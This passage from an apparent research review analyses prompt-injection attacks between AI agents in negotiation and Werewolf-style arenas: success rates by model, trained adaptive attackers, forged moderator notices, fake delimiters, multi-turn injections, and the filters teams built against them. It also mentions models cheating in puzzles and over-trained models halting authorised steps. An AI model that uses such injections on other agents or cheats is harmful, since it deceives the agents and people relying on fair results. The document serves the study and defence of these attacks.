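### Success rates by model in the public competition

Dziemian and colleagues also report attack success rates from their public competition for each setting and each of the 13 models. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents using tools such as email and shopping software, 3.1% against agents operating a computer through screenshots, and 2.5% against coding agents.

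Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5%. The rates were 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, both smaller Claude models, and 4.8% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All of these models now have successors.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rate and a model's score on graduate-level science questions was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same science score but very different attack success rates. The developer mattered more than the score, probably because each company trains its models differently.

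The 17-fold gap between Gemini and Opus depends partly on the competition's concealment requirement. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% rate. Opus met the remaining criteria in about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini therefore took the harmful action about eight times as often as Opus.

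A third way to compare the models is to count how many scenarios participants broke at least once. They broke Gemini in all 37 main scenarios and Opus in 13, a less than threefold difference. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so persistent attackers kept finding ways to break even the robust models.

### What carries over to an opponent

Some of these findings probably apply when a rival sends injections in a live conversation, though neither the competition nor Bansal and colleagues' market tested this. There is no obvious reason why a model that mistakes a forged instruction in an email for a real one would do better when the forgery arrives in a chat. Arenas should therefore also have large differences between developers and no fully immune model.

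The exact rates shouldn't carry over, because several conditions differ:

- **Concealment:** a rival doesn't need the victim to hide anything. Once a seller's agent has accepted a low price, the deal is usually final, so the rate of harmful actions is the more relevant figure.
- **Role:** the competition's planted text mostly arrived in tool results, which rank below the user role that many harnesses give a rival's messages.
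- **Goal:** the competition's harmful actions were clearly against the user's interests, whereas a rival's request usually stays close to the victim's own task.
- **Information:** participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. A rival doesn't normally see its opponent's prompt.
- **Turns:** the attacker had one message and the agent had one turn to act on it, so the competition didn't test pressure over several rounds.

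The first three differences, and probably the last, suggest that an agent in an arena would be easier to exploit than the competition's rates imply, but the fourth suggests it would be harder.

### Trying again after a refusal

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Ten attempts would give about a 5% chance at Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, and about 59% at Gemini's 8.5%.

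In a small set of trials from October 2026, Qiao and colleagues tested whether repeating an adversarial message makes an agent more likely to obey it. They used A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, and Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model that is now far behind the best. A main agent passed requests to two others, one of which held a secret key and had been told not to reveal it. The attacker's message told that agent to ignore this instruction. The message failed in all five trials, but when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times in each trial, the agent revealed the key in three out of five.

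With only five trials of each kind, all three successes would have fallen in the repeated trials about one time in twelve even if repetition had made no difference. The result also doesn't show that repetition wore the agent down, because a constant 6% chance of success per attempt would also fit the data. At that rate, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 60% of the time, and five single attempts would all fail about 73% of the time.

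Qiao and colleagues also ran group chats in which three agents and a human-controlled participant took turns for up to ten messages. One agent had a secret, which it revealed in one case, and the other two didn't repeat it. Injected prompts that tried to make agents break simple rules, such as not using numbers, succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time. Each test had only three to five runs.

Repetition matters more in a negotiation than these small trials can show, because the attacker needs only one acceptance. If the camera's seller rejects forged notices in the first four rounds but accepts one in the fifth, the camera still sells for $310. The attacker can also adapt its next message to each refusal.

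In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how much this feedback helps. One attacker revised its message after seeing each of the target's responses, while another made the same number of unrelated attempts. The attacker with feedback succeeded more often, especially when both had many attempts. But the target had no record of failed attempts, whereas an opponent in a negotiation keeps them in its context. Past attempts might make the opponent suspicious, or they might help the attacker if the opponent's polite refusals contain small concessions that it later sticks to.

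An attacker can avoid this risk by practising on a copy of the target. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red, a model trained to find injections, practise on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent running the machine takes messages from customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine with a message that included fabricated data identifying the sender as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This attack is closer to an arena than one planted in a web page, because the attacker wrote to the agent as a customer would.

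### Rates for current models

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, tested newer models in September 2026 on AgentDyn, a set of 560 injection cases covering shopping, software projects and everyday tasks. A fixed attack that presents its goal as an important instruction failed every time against five recent models. The researchers then used a small language model as the attacker. They had trained it on other models, rewarding it whenever its injected text worked, and it made ten attempts at each case.

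| Target | Fixed attack | Trained attacker, per attempt | Trained attacker, at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with added training against injection | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |

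Repeating an attack helped less than it would have if the attempts were independent. At the 21.4% success rate per attempt measured against GPT-6-Luna, ten independent attempts would have a 91% chance of at least one success, but the measured figure was 47.3%. In some cases every attempt failed, while in others the attack succeeded easily. Within ten attempts, the attacker succeeded in 80% of the software cases but only 15% of the shopping cases. A rival that has failed several times may therefore be in a situation where the model is hard to fool and more attempts of the same kind would achieve little.

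The order in the table also depends on how the attacker was trained. When Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further against Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate over ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Its success rate against Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injection, rose from 22.0% to 73.9%, although the attacker had not been trained against that model.

Damianakis and Psounis compared fixed and adaptive attacks in November 2026 on AgentDojo, a set of tasks involving banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, the fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios, while an adaptive attacker from Yin and colleagues succeeded in 84.1% with 41 attempts at each. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed attack succeeded in only 4 of 97 scenarios, and the best adaptive attacker in 6, even with up to 529 attempts at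 each. The researchers didn't test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 because of the cost.

The low figure for Haiku could mean that the model is robust, or that nobody has yet trained a good attacker against it. Yin and colleagues showed that these are hard to tell apart. When they trained their attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, its success rate stayed at zero because it had no successful attempts to learn from. When they first trained it on two easier models, its success rate against GPT-5.6-Terra reached 45.0% over ten attempts.

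OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 found lower attack success rates than Yin and colleagues did. Wallace and colleagues replayed the attacks from the public competition, and none succeeded against GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red could write new attacks for the same scenarios, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded. Yin and colleagues measured success rates of 18.3% per attempt against GPT-5.6-Terra and 69.6% against GPT-5.6-Luna. The studies used different tasks, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 at a higher reasoning setting. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on attacks by GPT-Red, the same attacker that wrote the new attacks in its test.

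### Why fixed attacks understate the danger

A fixed set of attacks usually consists of messages that worked on earlier models. If developers train new models on those messages or similar ones, the models may learn to recognise the wording without becoming harder to fool in general. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason for training an automated attacker, since a model can overfit to the small sets of attacks that humans write.

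Even without such training, the average over a fixed set of messages can hide a few that work very well, as may have happened with the Wikipedia strategies. An attacker who can also rewrite the messages may find one that works better than any in the set.

Messages found for one model often fail on another, which further lowers the success rate of a fixed set of attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight, and many failed. Dziemian and colleagues also retested successful attacks on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time against each of the other models. A fixed set collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost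 immune.

Adaptive tests can overstate the danger in an ordinary match. Damianakis and Psounis say their setup deliberately favours the attacker, which knows the exact task and gets hundreds of attempts. A rival in a ten-turn negotiation gets perhaps five messages and usually can't restart. Its success rate probably falls between the two measurements, and closer to the adaptive one if its developer could practise on the same model beforehand.

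### The same attacker against different opponents

In Yin and colleagues' study, the same attacker succeeded in 71% of its attempts against DeepSeek-v4-flash and 7% against Gemini 3.6 Flash. An agent with similar abilities could therefore look like an excellent or a mediocre negotiator in an arena, depending on which models it faced. In Bansal and colleagues' market, a seller using the strong injection could take every payment when the buyers ran on GPT-4o but would gain almost nothing when they ran on Sonnet 4.5.

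The MIT competition and the AGI-thon avoided this variation by running every agent on one model, but their rankings then depend on that model's weaknesses.

In an arena with many models, an agent's results can also change when a developer updates one of its opponents. The models it practised against matter too, because the retested attacks suggest that a message developed against a robust model is more likely to work on the other models than one developed against a weak model.

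Operators could reveal the pattern by publishing each agent's results against each opponent model. An agent that relies on injection would probably win heavily against a few models and do about as well as other agents against the rest. An honest agent that is good at exploiting weak bargainers might show the same pattern, so operators would still need to read the messages.

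## What happens to the results when players filter their rivals' messages?

An injecting agent's results also depend on whether and how its rivals filter messages, which means blocking, shortening, summarising or reformatting them before the deciding model reads them. At least six AGI-thon teams and a finalist in the Taotian challenge gave their agents a filter. None of them published results for the same agent with and without its filter, so the evidence comes from the agents' designs and rankings.

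### The filters and their weak points

Every AGI-thon agent had to run on Llama 3.1 70B, so any model-based filter used the same model that the attackers had practised against. Ying and colleagues found that agents often recognise an injection when asked about it, so a separate call used only to check whether a message is an attack could still catch one that the playing model would obey.

The winning agent had the most thorough filter. According to *Team 6 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, it reformatted every incoming message to keep only information relevant to the game. It also stored raw facts in a small memory that only its own logical rules could use, so that other players' words couldn't contaminate its reasoning. The reformatting should remove a command to ignore all instructions, which contains no game facts, but it might keep a false game fact. For example, an extractor could easily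 record Team 14's claim that the moderator had made it a second Seer, because the claim is about roles. If a model did the extracting, which Team 6 doesn't specify, that model still had to read the raw message, including any injected commands.

Team 6 also gave each player a single-character codename, so that a jailbroken agent would leak meaningless codes. But the agent has to use real names whenever it speaks or votes. If its code turns codenames back into real names in everything the agent sends, it does the same to a leak. A werewolf can also confess without naming anyone.

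Team 9's agent, which sent the forged points notices, summarised each message from another player in 20 words. The summary prompt included an instruction to ignore anyone who posed as the moderator or announced new rules. An attacker then has to fool two model calls, and the second receives only the 20-word summary from the first. The limit also affects honest players, because a Doctor can't list every night's protection and explain how it fits the deaths in 20 words.

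Hu and colleagues built a classifier for Team 13 that sorts messages into dangerous and harmless ones. Their example of a dangerous message is one forged to look as if it came from the moderator. Their own agent falsely claimed that the Seer had privately vouched for it, and a similar classifier might well have let that message through because it wasn't presented as coming from the moderator. Accepting or rejecting whole messages is also a problem when a speech contains both a real accusation and a forged notice, because the agent must either lose the accusation or read the notice.

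Team 5 considered it dangerous even to read another player's messages. When its agent played a werewolf, it read only messages from the moderator. This hurts a werewolf less than it would hurt a villager, since the werewolves already know who is on which side, but the agent can't notice a Seer who reveals itself in the debate or answer an accusation. When the agent played a villager, according to *AGI-thon Werewolf Agent Team 5 Implementation*, it used what the team called a "fairly naive" approach. It checked the first 70 characters of a message for a jailbreak and, if they looked harmless, checked the first 150. If either part looked like a jailbreak, it ignored the message.

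Short samples probably protect the judging model, because an injection that could take it over is hard to fit into 70 characters. But 150 characters is only about 25 words. Team 9's agent put its forged notice after an ordinary statement, so Team 5's filter could have approved the statement without judging the notice.

*Team 30 submission for Werewofl AGI-thon* describes an agent built mainly around defence, which cut rivals' messages to a limited length. This removes an injection at the end of a long message but not a short one at the start. The developer also considered a list of banned words but dropped it after a few experiments showed no difference. The submission doesn't explain this result, but a likely reason is that many attacks in the tournament used the same words as the game itself, such as "moderator", "vote" and "werewolf".

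*Team 28 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon* includes a related filter that replaces phrases such as "you must", "forget" and "new rule:" with a placeholder but leaves the rest of the sentence. An order that begins "you must vote for Mason" reaches the model as a placeholder followed by "vote for mason". A notice about a points system could easily avoid every listed phrase.

Team 28's code does contain one stronger defence, which reads the sender's name attached to each message without calling a model. It lets the real moderator's messages through unchanged and filters everyone else's. This check doesn't stop a player from lying in its own name, as Team 14's player did.

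The Taotian finalist marked genuine system information with XML-like tags and, according to Alimama Tech, added examples of both genuine and forged messages to the prompt. Rivals could type the same tags. The finalist's code could have removed angle brackets from speeches or used a tag name that rivals couldn't guess, but the published account mentions neither. Fake tags are still a problem for newer models. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) assume that software keeps untrusted text inside its labelled block, but note that attackers can still trick the model with fake delimiters.

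### Did filters cost Team 14 first place?

Team 14's agent won the preliminary round and came fifth in the final. Its developer noticed that the top teams summarised other agents' messages instead of passing them to the model unchanged, "so a lot of our gaslighting was lost". If the developer is right, the filters changed the ranking.

The agent assembled each speech from five parts, choosing each part at random from two or three stock passages, and had the model reword the result slightly. A typical speech has about 170 words. A 20-word summary could plausibly keep only the player's claim to be the Seer and an accusation, both of which any werewolf can make, and drop the invented conversations and endorsements that supported the claim.

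The leading teams' reports only partly support the developer. Team 6 did reformat every message. In *Team 8 (PackMind) submission for Werewolf AGI-thon 2 place winner submission*, Akhmetzyanov, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that kept notes on accusations, alliances and defences. They present the notes as a way to follow trust and suspicion and don't mention jailbreaks. It is unclear whether the model also saw the full messages. The agent also checked whether each public reply revealed too much before sending it, which could stop a forced confession even if an injection had worked.

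Several other changes could explain the fall equally well:

- Teams could resubmit. They saw the preliminary results on Saturday morning and had until 7 p.m. to improve their agents. Hu and colleagues, for example, removed a step in which their agent reflected on its answer, because the extra time had caused three timeouts in the preliminary round.
- The preliminary round was optional, so the final probably included agents that Team 14 had never faced.
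- An agent played only dozens of games in the preliminary round. Over 50 games, chance alone typically shifts a win rate by about 7 percentage points.
- *About* lists three counts for the preliminary round: wins, wins in which the agent survived, and failures to respond. Team 14 designed its agent to avoid being voted out. If survival earned extra credit, that would have helped it, and the scoring rules on the same page mention only wins and penalties.
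- Team 14's agent had no filter of its own. It ignored most of what others said, but its model still read the discussion in order to reword speeches and to vote with the majority. New injections in the final could have affected both steps.

The developer's explanation is therefore a reasonable hypothesis from someone who had read the rivals' descriptions or code. Testing it would require the same agent to play the same rivals twice, first with the rivals' filters on and then with them off.

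### The organisers' games without jailbreaking agents

After the tournament, Sentient collected the top eight to ten agents, excluded those it classed as jailbreakers and ran more games. Nadkarni and colleagues published the results for eight agents, each of which played 1,124 games. A game has eight players, so all eight agents took part in every game.

The werewolves won 65% of these games, so an agent that was a werewolf more often had an advantage. One agent, Otto, was a werewolf in 188 games, and another, Mary, in 310. The last column of the table corrects for this by averaging each agent's two win rates, with a weight of one quarter for its games as a werewolf and three quarters for its games on the villagers' side.

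| Agent | How it handled messages | Win rate | Corrected for role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | Picked stock phrases, which the model reworded | 46.3% | 46.6% |
| Kim | Kept notes on messages it judged important | 44.3% | 43.6% |
| Pedro | Unmodified starter agent, with the full chat history | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| James | Kept notes with guesses about every player's role | 43.8% | 43.4% |
| Otto | Slightly modified version of the same starter agent | 42.2% | 45.2% |
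| Julia | No description | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Tom | No description | 39.1% | 39.0% |
| Mary | Slightly modified version of the second starter agent | 38.8% | 38.1% |

Chance could explain most of the differences near the top. Every count in the organisers' data is even, which would be very unlikely unless their software recorded each game twice. If it did, there were only 562 games, and each win rate is uncertain by about two percentage points instead of one and a half. The top five agents are hard to separate with either margin.

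The agent Pedro, which gave the model the whole chat history with no protection, came third and did as well as agents that selected or organised what they read. Selecting messages therefore brought no visible advantage when nobody attacked, and it did no clear overall harm either. Kim won only 28% of its games as the Seer, compared with Pedro's 41%, but Kim's prompt also told the Seer to stay hidden, so its notes may not be the reason. Nadkarni and colleagues write that Kim had a high win rate as Seer and Doctor, but in their data it came seventh of eight in both roles.

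If the organisers chose the eight to ten agents from the final ranking, Pedro did quite well without protection in a tournament full of injections, and the attacks were less devastating than the defences suggest. But the organisers may have removed the jailbreakers first and then taken the best of the rest.

The tournament winner, Team 6's agent, is hard to identify in these results because none of the descriptions mentions reformatted messages or codenames. It could be Julia or Tom, which came sixth and seventh, or the organisers may have described it incompletely or left it out. If it was Julia or Tom, much of its advantage in the final came from resisting attacks, and that advantage would have disappeared without the attackers.

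### Was the leading agent Team 14's?

Lisa closely resembles Team 14's agent. Nadkarni and colleagues write that Lisa chose at random among three utterances and used the model only to rephrase or improve them. Team 14's published code also picks stock passages at random, mostly from sets of three, and has the model reword them. Lisa was the best werewolf of the eight, winning 74% of its games in that role, which fits an agent designed to survive votes. Team 14's fifth place in the final would also have qualified it for the organisers' selection.

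Other details fit less well. Lisa chose its utterance according to its role and the latest message, while Team 14's agent claimed to be the Seer whatever its actual role. Lisa based its votes on its internal state and the message history, while Team 14's agent mostly asked the model whom the group suspected. The organisers may have described the code loosely, but another team could also have had the same idea. The match is likely but unproven, because the names Lisa and Kim don't identify the teams.

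The organisers defined jailbreakers as agents that posed as the moderator or rewrote the rules. If Lisa was Team 14's agent, they tolerated a player that falsely claimed the moderator had added a second Seer, although its own developer accepted that this was a form of jailbreak. In practice, they would then have treated only impersonation as jailbreaking and let players misstate the rules in their own names. The organisers also used transcripts of winning players as training data for better reasoning, so that data would have included speeches built on this lie.

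If Lisa was a different agent, Team 14's agent was either not selected or excluded as a jailbreaker. If it was excluded, stating false rules would count as jailbreaking, no matter who states them. *Team 1 submission* is harder to classify under either definition, because its agent published fake "inner thoughts" without posing as anyone else or changing a rule.

Team 14's explanation would also predict Lisa's first place. At least two of Lisa's opponents, Pedro and probably Otto, read every speech in full, so invented support for a claim would have reached them intact. But Lisa's lead is small, so this is weak evidence.

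### What filters cost in ordinary use

Security researchers measure how much a filter hurts an agent's performance by counting the tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Performance drops most clearly with filters that remove every instruction. *PISanitizer* (2025) tests such a filter on AgentDojo. Without attacks, the agent completed 82% of tasks unprotected and 71% with the filter. In 11 of the 13 tasks that the filter affected, it had removed a harmless instruction that the agent needed.

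Other filters reduce performance much less. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports that its filter lowered performance on the same benchmark by only 2%, to 79.4%. It found larger losses for two competing methods, one that often raised false alarms and one that sometimes deleted harmless content. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise notes that detectors, which decide whether text contains an attack, tend to reduce performance. *CommandSans* (2025) proposes deleting single tokens instead of whole messages, so that a false alarm does not stop the agent. A player using that method would lose a few words of a speech, whereas Team 13's or Team 5's filter might discard all of it.

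*The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents' long-term memory, found no measurable harm from one kind of sanitisation, because the filter removed none of the 2,250 ordinary conversation turns it screened. A second defence, which looked for unusual messages, blocked one turn in each of three conversations. In one of those conversations, only 31% of the agent's later answers still matched the unprotected agent's word for word, because the missing turn had changed what the agent remembered afterwards. Changed answers aren't necessarily worse, and the average score rose slightly, though the researchers didn't count this as a benefit. The result suggests that, for a player that builds up notes over several days of a Werewolf game, one deleted speech can alter much of what follows.

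These small losses probably don't carry over to games, because ordinary emails and conversations contain few sentences that look like attacks, while Werewolf speeches and haggling contain many. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a filter that uses fixed rules instead of a model. It removes forged role headers and text in a tool's output that addresses the agent about its task or answer. The second rule makes sense for a bank statement, which shouldn't contain instructions for an agent, but in a Werewolf debate it would delete an ordinary request such as "you should vote for Mason". Another rule removes claims that a payee's account has changed. A developer could write a similar rule against claims of a second Seer, but only after thinking of that particular lie.

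Chen and colleagues define the prompt injection problem to exclude cases in which the agent should follow instructions in untrusted text when they agree with the user's request, so their definition does not cover a rival's offer.

Team 28's agent could mistake legal play for suspicious behavior. Besides filtering messages, it gave each player a suspicion score, adding one point for each word in a message from a list that included "vote", "werewolf" and "wolf". Terms such as "innocent" and "trust me" added half a point each. Suppose a real Seer, the player with the best evidence, announces that Mason is a werewolf and asks the others to vote for him. The Seer gets three points, because "werewolf" also contains "wolf", while a werewolf who replies "trust me, I'm innocent" gets one.

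Training a model to resist injections can cause a similar problem without any filter. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way sometimes stopped before a step their user had authorised, because the guidance for that step came from a tool. One model, told to finish a password change by itself, stopped to ask the user for a verification code it could have looked up. The researchers then trained models on examples in which legitimate guidance and injected instructions arrive through the same route. For one model, the attack success rate fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, and performance without attacks fell by only one percentage point, compared with seven for an earlier method. This approach seems better suited to games than deletion is, since the model learns to separate the two kinds of text. However, the researchers tested it only on attacks that were not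 tailored to the target model.

They also recommend always reporting task performance alongside the attack success rate, because an agent that gives up early is hard to attack. Team 5's werewolf is an extreme example. It read no speeches, so no speech could inject it, and it would get a perfect score if the only measure were how well it resisted injections.

### Adaptive attackers and the composition of the field

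*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that filters reduce attack success on curated sets of attacks but do worse against adaptive attackers, such as those who spread an instruction over several turns. Most of the Werewolf filters judged or shortened each message separately, so they could miss an instruction spread this way. A player could mention a supposed points system on the first day, refer to it casually on the second and ask for confessions on the third, without any single speech looking like an order.

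Chen and colleagues studied trained models rather than filters, but their results show how much more often adaptive attacks can succeed than fixed ones. Against the best earlier defence of this type, fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, while the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Their own method reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 78.8% to 8.8% when the attacker had 800 attempts per task, with no noticeable loss of ordinary performance.

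Whether a filter helps also depends on how often rivals attack. In the *PISanitizer* results, the agent completed 82% of tasks without the filter and 71% with it when there were no attacks, and 40% and 67% when every task contained one. If a share q of tasks contains an attack, the unprotected agent therefore completes roughly 0.82 − 0.42q of them and the filtered agent 0.71 − 0.04q. The two are equal at q ≈ 0.29, so below that share the filter reduces the number of tasks completed. This calculation leaves aside the harm done by attacks that succeed.

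In a two-player negotiation, this filter helps only if at least 29% of rivals inject. In an eight-player game, where any of seven rivals can attack everyone at once, about 5% is enough, because the chance that at least one of them injects is then 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30. The exact figures come from office tasks and won't hold for Werewolf, but the same filter can raise an agent's rank against one group of opponents and lower it against another. So when Sentient removed the jailbreaking agents, the defences built against them stopped helping, and any agent whose defence discarded useful information still lost that information.

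## How does the arena's channel design change what is measured?

When players filter their own input, two agents in the same match can read different versions of one message. The arena's operator can instead decide for everyone which channels exist (the routes by which text reaches an agent), what a message may contain, and what the surrounding code checks. Each decision blocks some attacks, but most also block something a good honest player does, so the scores measure a narrower skill.

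### Offers without words

A structured channel accepts only fixed fields, such as a price. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran a freight-pricing tournament between shippers and carriers. Each pair had up to 12 turns, and on each turn a player could only offer a price, accept or reject. Agents can't use such a channel to send a forged notice or ask for a rival's reservation value.

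The channel also blocks honest arguments and verbal bluffs. Under these rules, the camera's buyer couldn't mention its age, and the seller couldn't falsely claim that another buyer was waiting. Players can still mislead each other by opening far from their limit and conceding slowly, so the tournament measures how well an agent sets and adjusts a price.

Nine language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters played under these rules alongside conventional negotiating programs. The models did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. These models are far behind today's best, and the result concerns only pricing, since a model that persuades well had no way to show it.

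Many negotiation arenas combine typed moves with free talk. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), each turn consists of two or three sentences of dialogue and a structured offer. The harness prints the current offer in a separate section of the prompt, so the receiving agent can check any claim about it. Because offers are typed, a rival's sentence can't directly become a deal. But the agent still reads that sentence before choosing its move, so an injection can still work.

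An arena that lets agents talk freely can measure influence that doesn't depend on injection. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six parties negotiate over a construction project and told one agent to sabotage the talks by isolating another party. The agents put deals in tags that code could score. By arguing for particular deals, saboteurs could change how the others behaved and build a coalition against their target. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but this behaviour could not be measured for any model in an arena where agents exchange only numbers.

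In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a program chooses the counterpart's action and price, and a language model then writes a message to match. An injection that took over the language model could change the counterpart's message but not its price. Unless the program takes arguments into account, honest persuasion can't change the price either.

Typed fields protect an agent only if none of them accepts free text. *LLM-X* (2026) describes an exchange between people's personal agents in which a gateway checks that every message fits a fixed type before delivery. The paper lists this check as a defence against prompt injection. If an offer type included a comment field, a message could pass the check and still carry a forged notice.

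### Length limits

A length limit mainly stops attacks that need space, such as a long imitation of the receiving model's own reasoning. Short forgeries still fit, and players forged official notices under the speech limits of both Werewolf tournaments. The forged line in the camera sale is about 20 words long.

Careful honest play, such as comparing several days of votes, often needs longer messages. A tight limit on message length therefore favours bare assertion over evidence, and the arena measures less of the reasoning that social games are supposed to test.

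Limiting the number of messages gives an attacker fewer attempts and honest players fewer chances to question a suspicious claim.

### Four channels in one competition

MindGames, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, ran four games whose channels ranged from silence to open debate. Teams entered 944 agents. The organisers and participating teams describe the games in *MINDGAMES* (2026):

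- **Colonel Blotto** has no chat. In each round, two players secretly divide 20 units among three fields, and whoever commits more units to a field wins it. The game measures how well an agent predicts its rival's choices, and a player can mislead only through its pattern of play.
- **Codenames** has two teams of two. One player gives its partner a one-word clue and a number, and the partner guesses which words on the board the clue refers to. In the published example, the game's engine announces the clue in its own wording, so any other text from the player would not reach the rivals.
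- **The three-player Prisoner's Dilemma** allows one chat message per player in each of five rounds. Each player then privately chooses to cooperate with or defect against each of the others. Promises and betrayal count here, and one team told its agent to build trust by cooperating early and then defect.
- **Secret Mafia** is a six-player relative of Werewolf with open discussion by day. The agent that came first in the division without a limit on model size chose among four tones of voice, from aggressive to withdrawn, depending on the state of the game.

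Colonel Blotto gives players no way to send an injection, and Codenames leaves almost no room for one. An injection could have worked in the other two games, but the MindGames paper reports none between players. Unfamiliarity with injections probably doesn't explain their absence, because the paper's contributors include Nadkarni and Jiang, who had already sorted the AGI-thon's jailbreaks into groups.

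The organisers released logs of 29,571 games, including what each player read and wrote. The logs have fields for who won and why the game ended, but no field for injections, so finding one would require searching the text. The 13,770 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Secret Mafia are the obvious place to look.

### A moderator that players can't imitate

The MindGames engine labels its own messages with the player number −1 and each player's messages with that player's number. The labels are ordinary text in the same observation, so a player could type the engine's label inside its own message. The paper describes no step that removes labels typed by players.

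Operators can guard against forged moderator notices by deleting the moderator's label from players' messages or by marking genuine notices with a random code that changes every game. They can also have the harness restate the rules, the round number and the current offer after each rival message. In the camera sale, a line showing that six rounds remain would contradict the forged notice that the last round had ended.

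This protection excludes almost no legitimate skill from the measurement, because honest players never need to pose as the referee. A player can still lie about the rules in its own name, as Team 14's agent did. A model may also fail to tell a real notice from a fake one, since Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can influence a model more than its label does.

The protection also fails if developers merge everything into one text themselves, as they had to on the platform that probably hosted the Taotian challenge. An operator can avoid this by assembling each agent's whole context, but then the arena no longer measures how well teams select and organise what their agents read.

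### The role of a rival's message

The operator also decides which role a rival's text receives. The core harness code published in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds each message to the other agent's history as a user message, as the MIT competition did, giving the rival a user's authority.

Placing an opponent's message in a tool result or in quotation marks should weaken direct commands and requests for a reply in a fixed format, but it probably does less against false claims. Changing the message's role is likely to reduce successful injections but not eliminate them, because a model can be influenced more by how a message is written than by its role label.

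A model trained to ignore instructions in tool results may also disregard legitimate requests, such as "vote for Mason". An arena that delivers speeches as tool results might therefore understate how persuasive an agent is. It might also change the ranking of the models, because developers differ in how thoroughly they train this behaviour. None of the game studies described so far ran the same match with a rival's text in two different message roles.

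### Code that checks moves and rules

In the freight tournament, code rejects any offer that falls outside the player's acceptable range or takes back an earlier concession. It also rejects an acceptance if the price is outside the accepting player's range. The same check in Wang and colleagues' splitting game would have blocked the worst results. With a minimum share of 30, the attacker could have gained at most 40 from GPT-OSS-120B instead of 65.

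Such a check doesn't prevent a bad deal inside the range, like the camera's sale at $310. It also stops the arena from testing whether an agent knows when to walk away, and many of Wang and colleagues' targets did not know.

Telling agents not to cheat is a weaker safeguard than checking their moves. Roth and colleagues varied the instructions in three single-player puzzles that contained planted ways to cheat. All five models cheated less when the prompt explicitly prohibited it, but some cheating continued.

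Code that extracts moves from free text makes mistakes. In one set of 30 free-text negotiations, Albayaydh and Zhao first counted a 90% success rate, but two of the three apparent failures were agreements that their program had missed. In one of them, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. An earlier version of the program had found agreements in only 70% of negotiations. A rival could exploit a crude program of this kind just by getting an agent to repeat the right word.

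Operators must also decide what happens after an invalid move, and the MindGames games handled this in different ways.

| Game | Consequence of invalid moves | Final-stage games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Two in a row lose the game | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue loses the game at once | 38.6% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The engine enters "cooperate" | None recorded |
| Secret Mafia | Two invalid votes in a row remove the player | 50.3% |

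These rules could reward an injection that merely confuses a rival. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, but if one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Since the engine turns an unreadable decision into cooperation, a message that made a rival answer in the wrong format would earn a defector 5 points. The error count would stay at zero, although the rival's raw reply would still be in the logs.

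Errors strongly influenced the rankings in Secret Mafia. The top agent in the small-model division made an error in 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them, and an opponent's error ended 61. The organisers conclude that the ranking mainly reflects who survived other agents' failures. These counts don't separate errors that other agents provoked from unprovoked ones. A simpler explanation is that weak agents make errors on their own, since one made errors in 111 of its 132 games.

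Strict format checks can distort results in a typed arena too. In the freight tournament, a player that breaks the format too often forfeits that negotiation and scores nothing if it has no other deal. One model tried three times to accept an offer while also entering a price, and forfeited. The smallest Llama model in the tournament closed deals on only 38% of days but ranked significantly above a rule-based carrier that closed deals every day, because that carrier lost money on average.

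### Turning free text into fields

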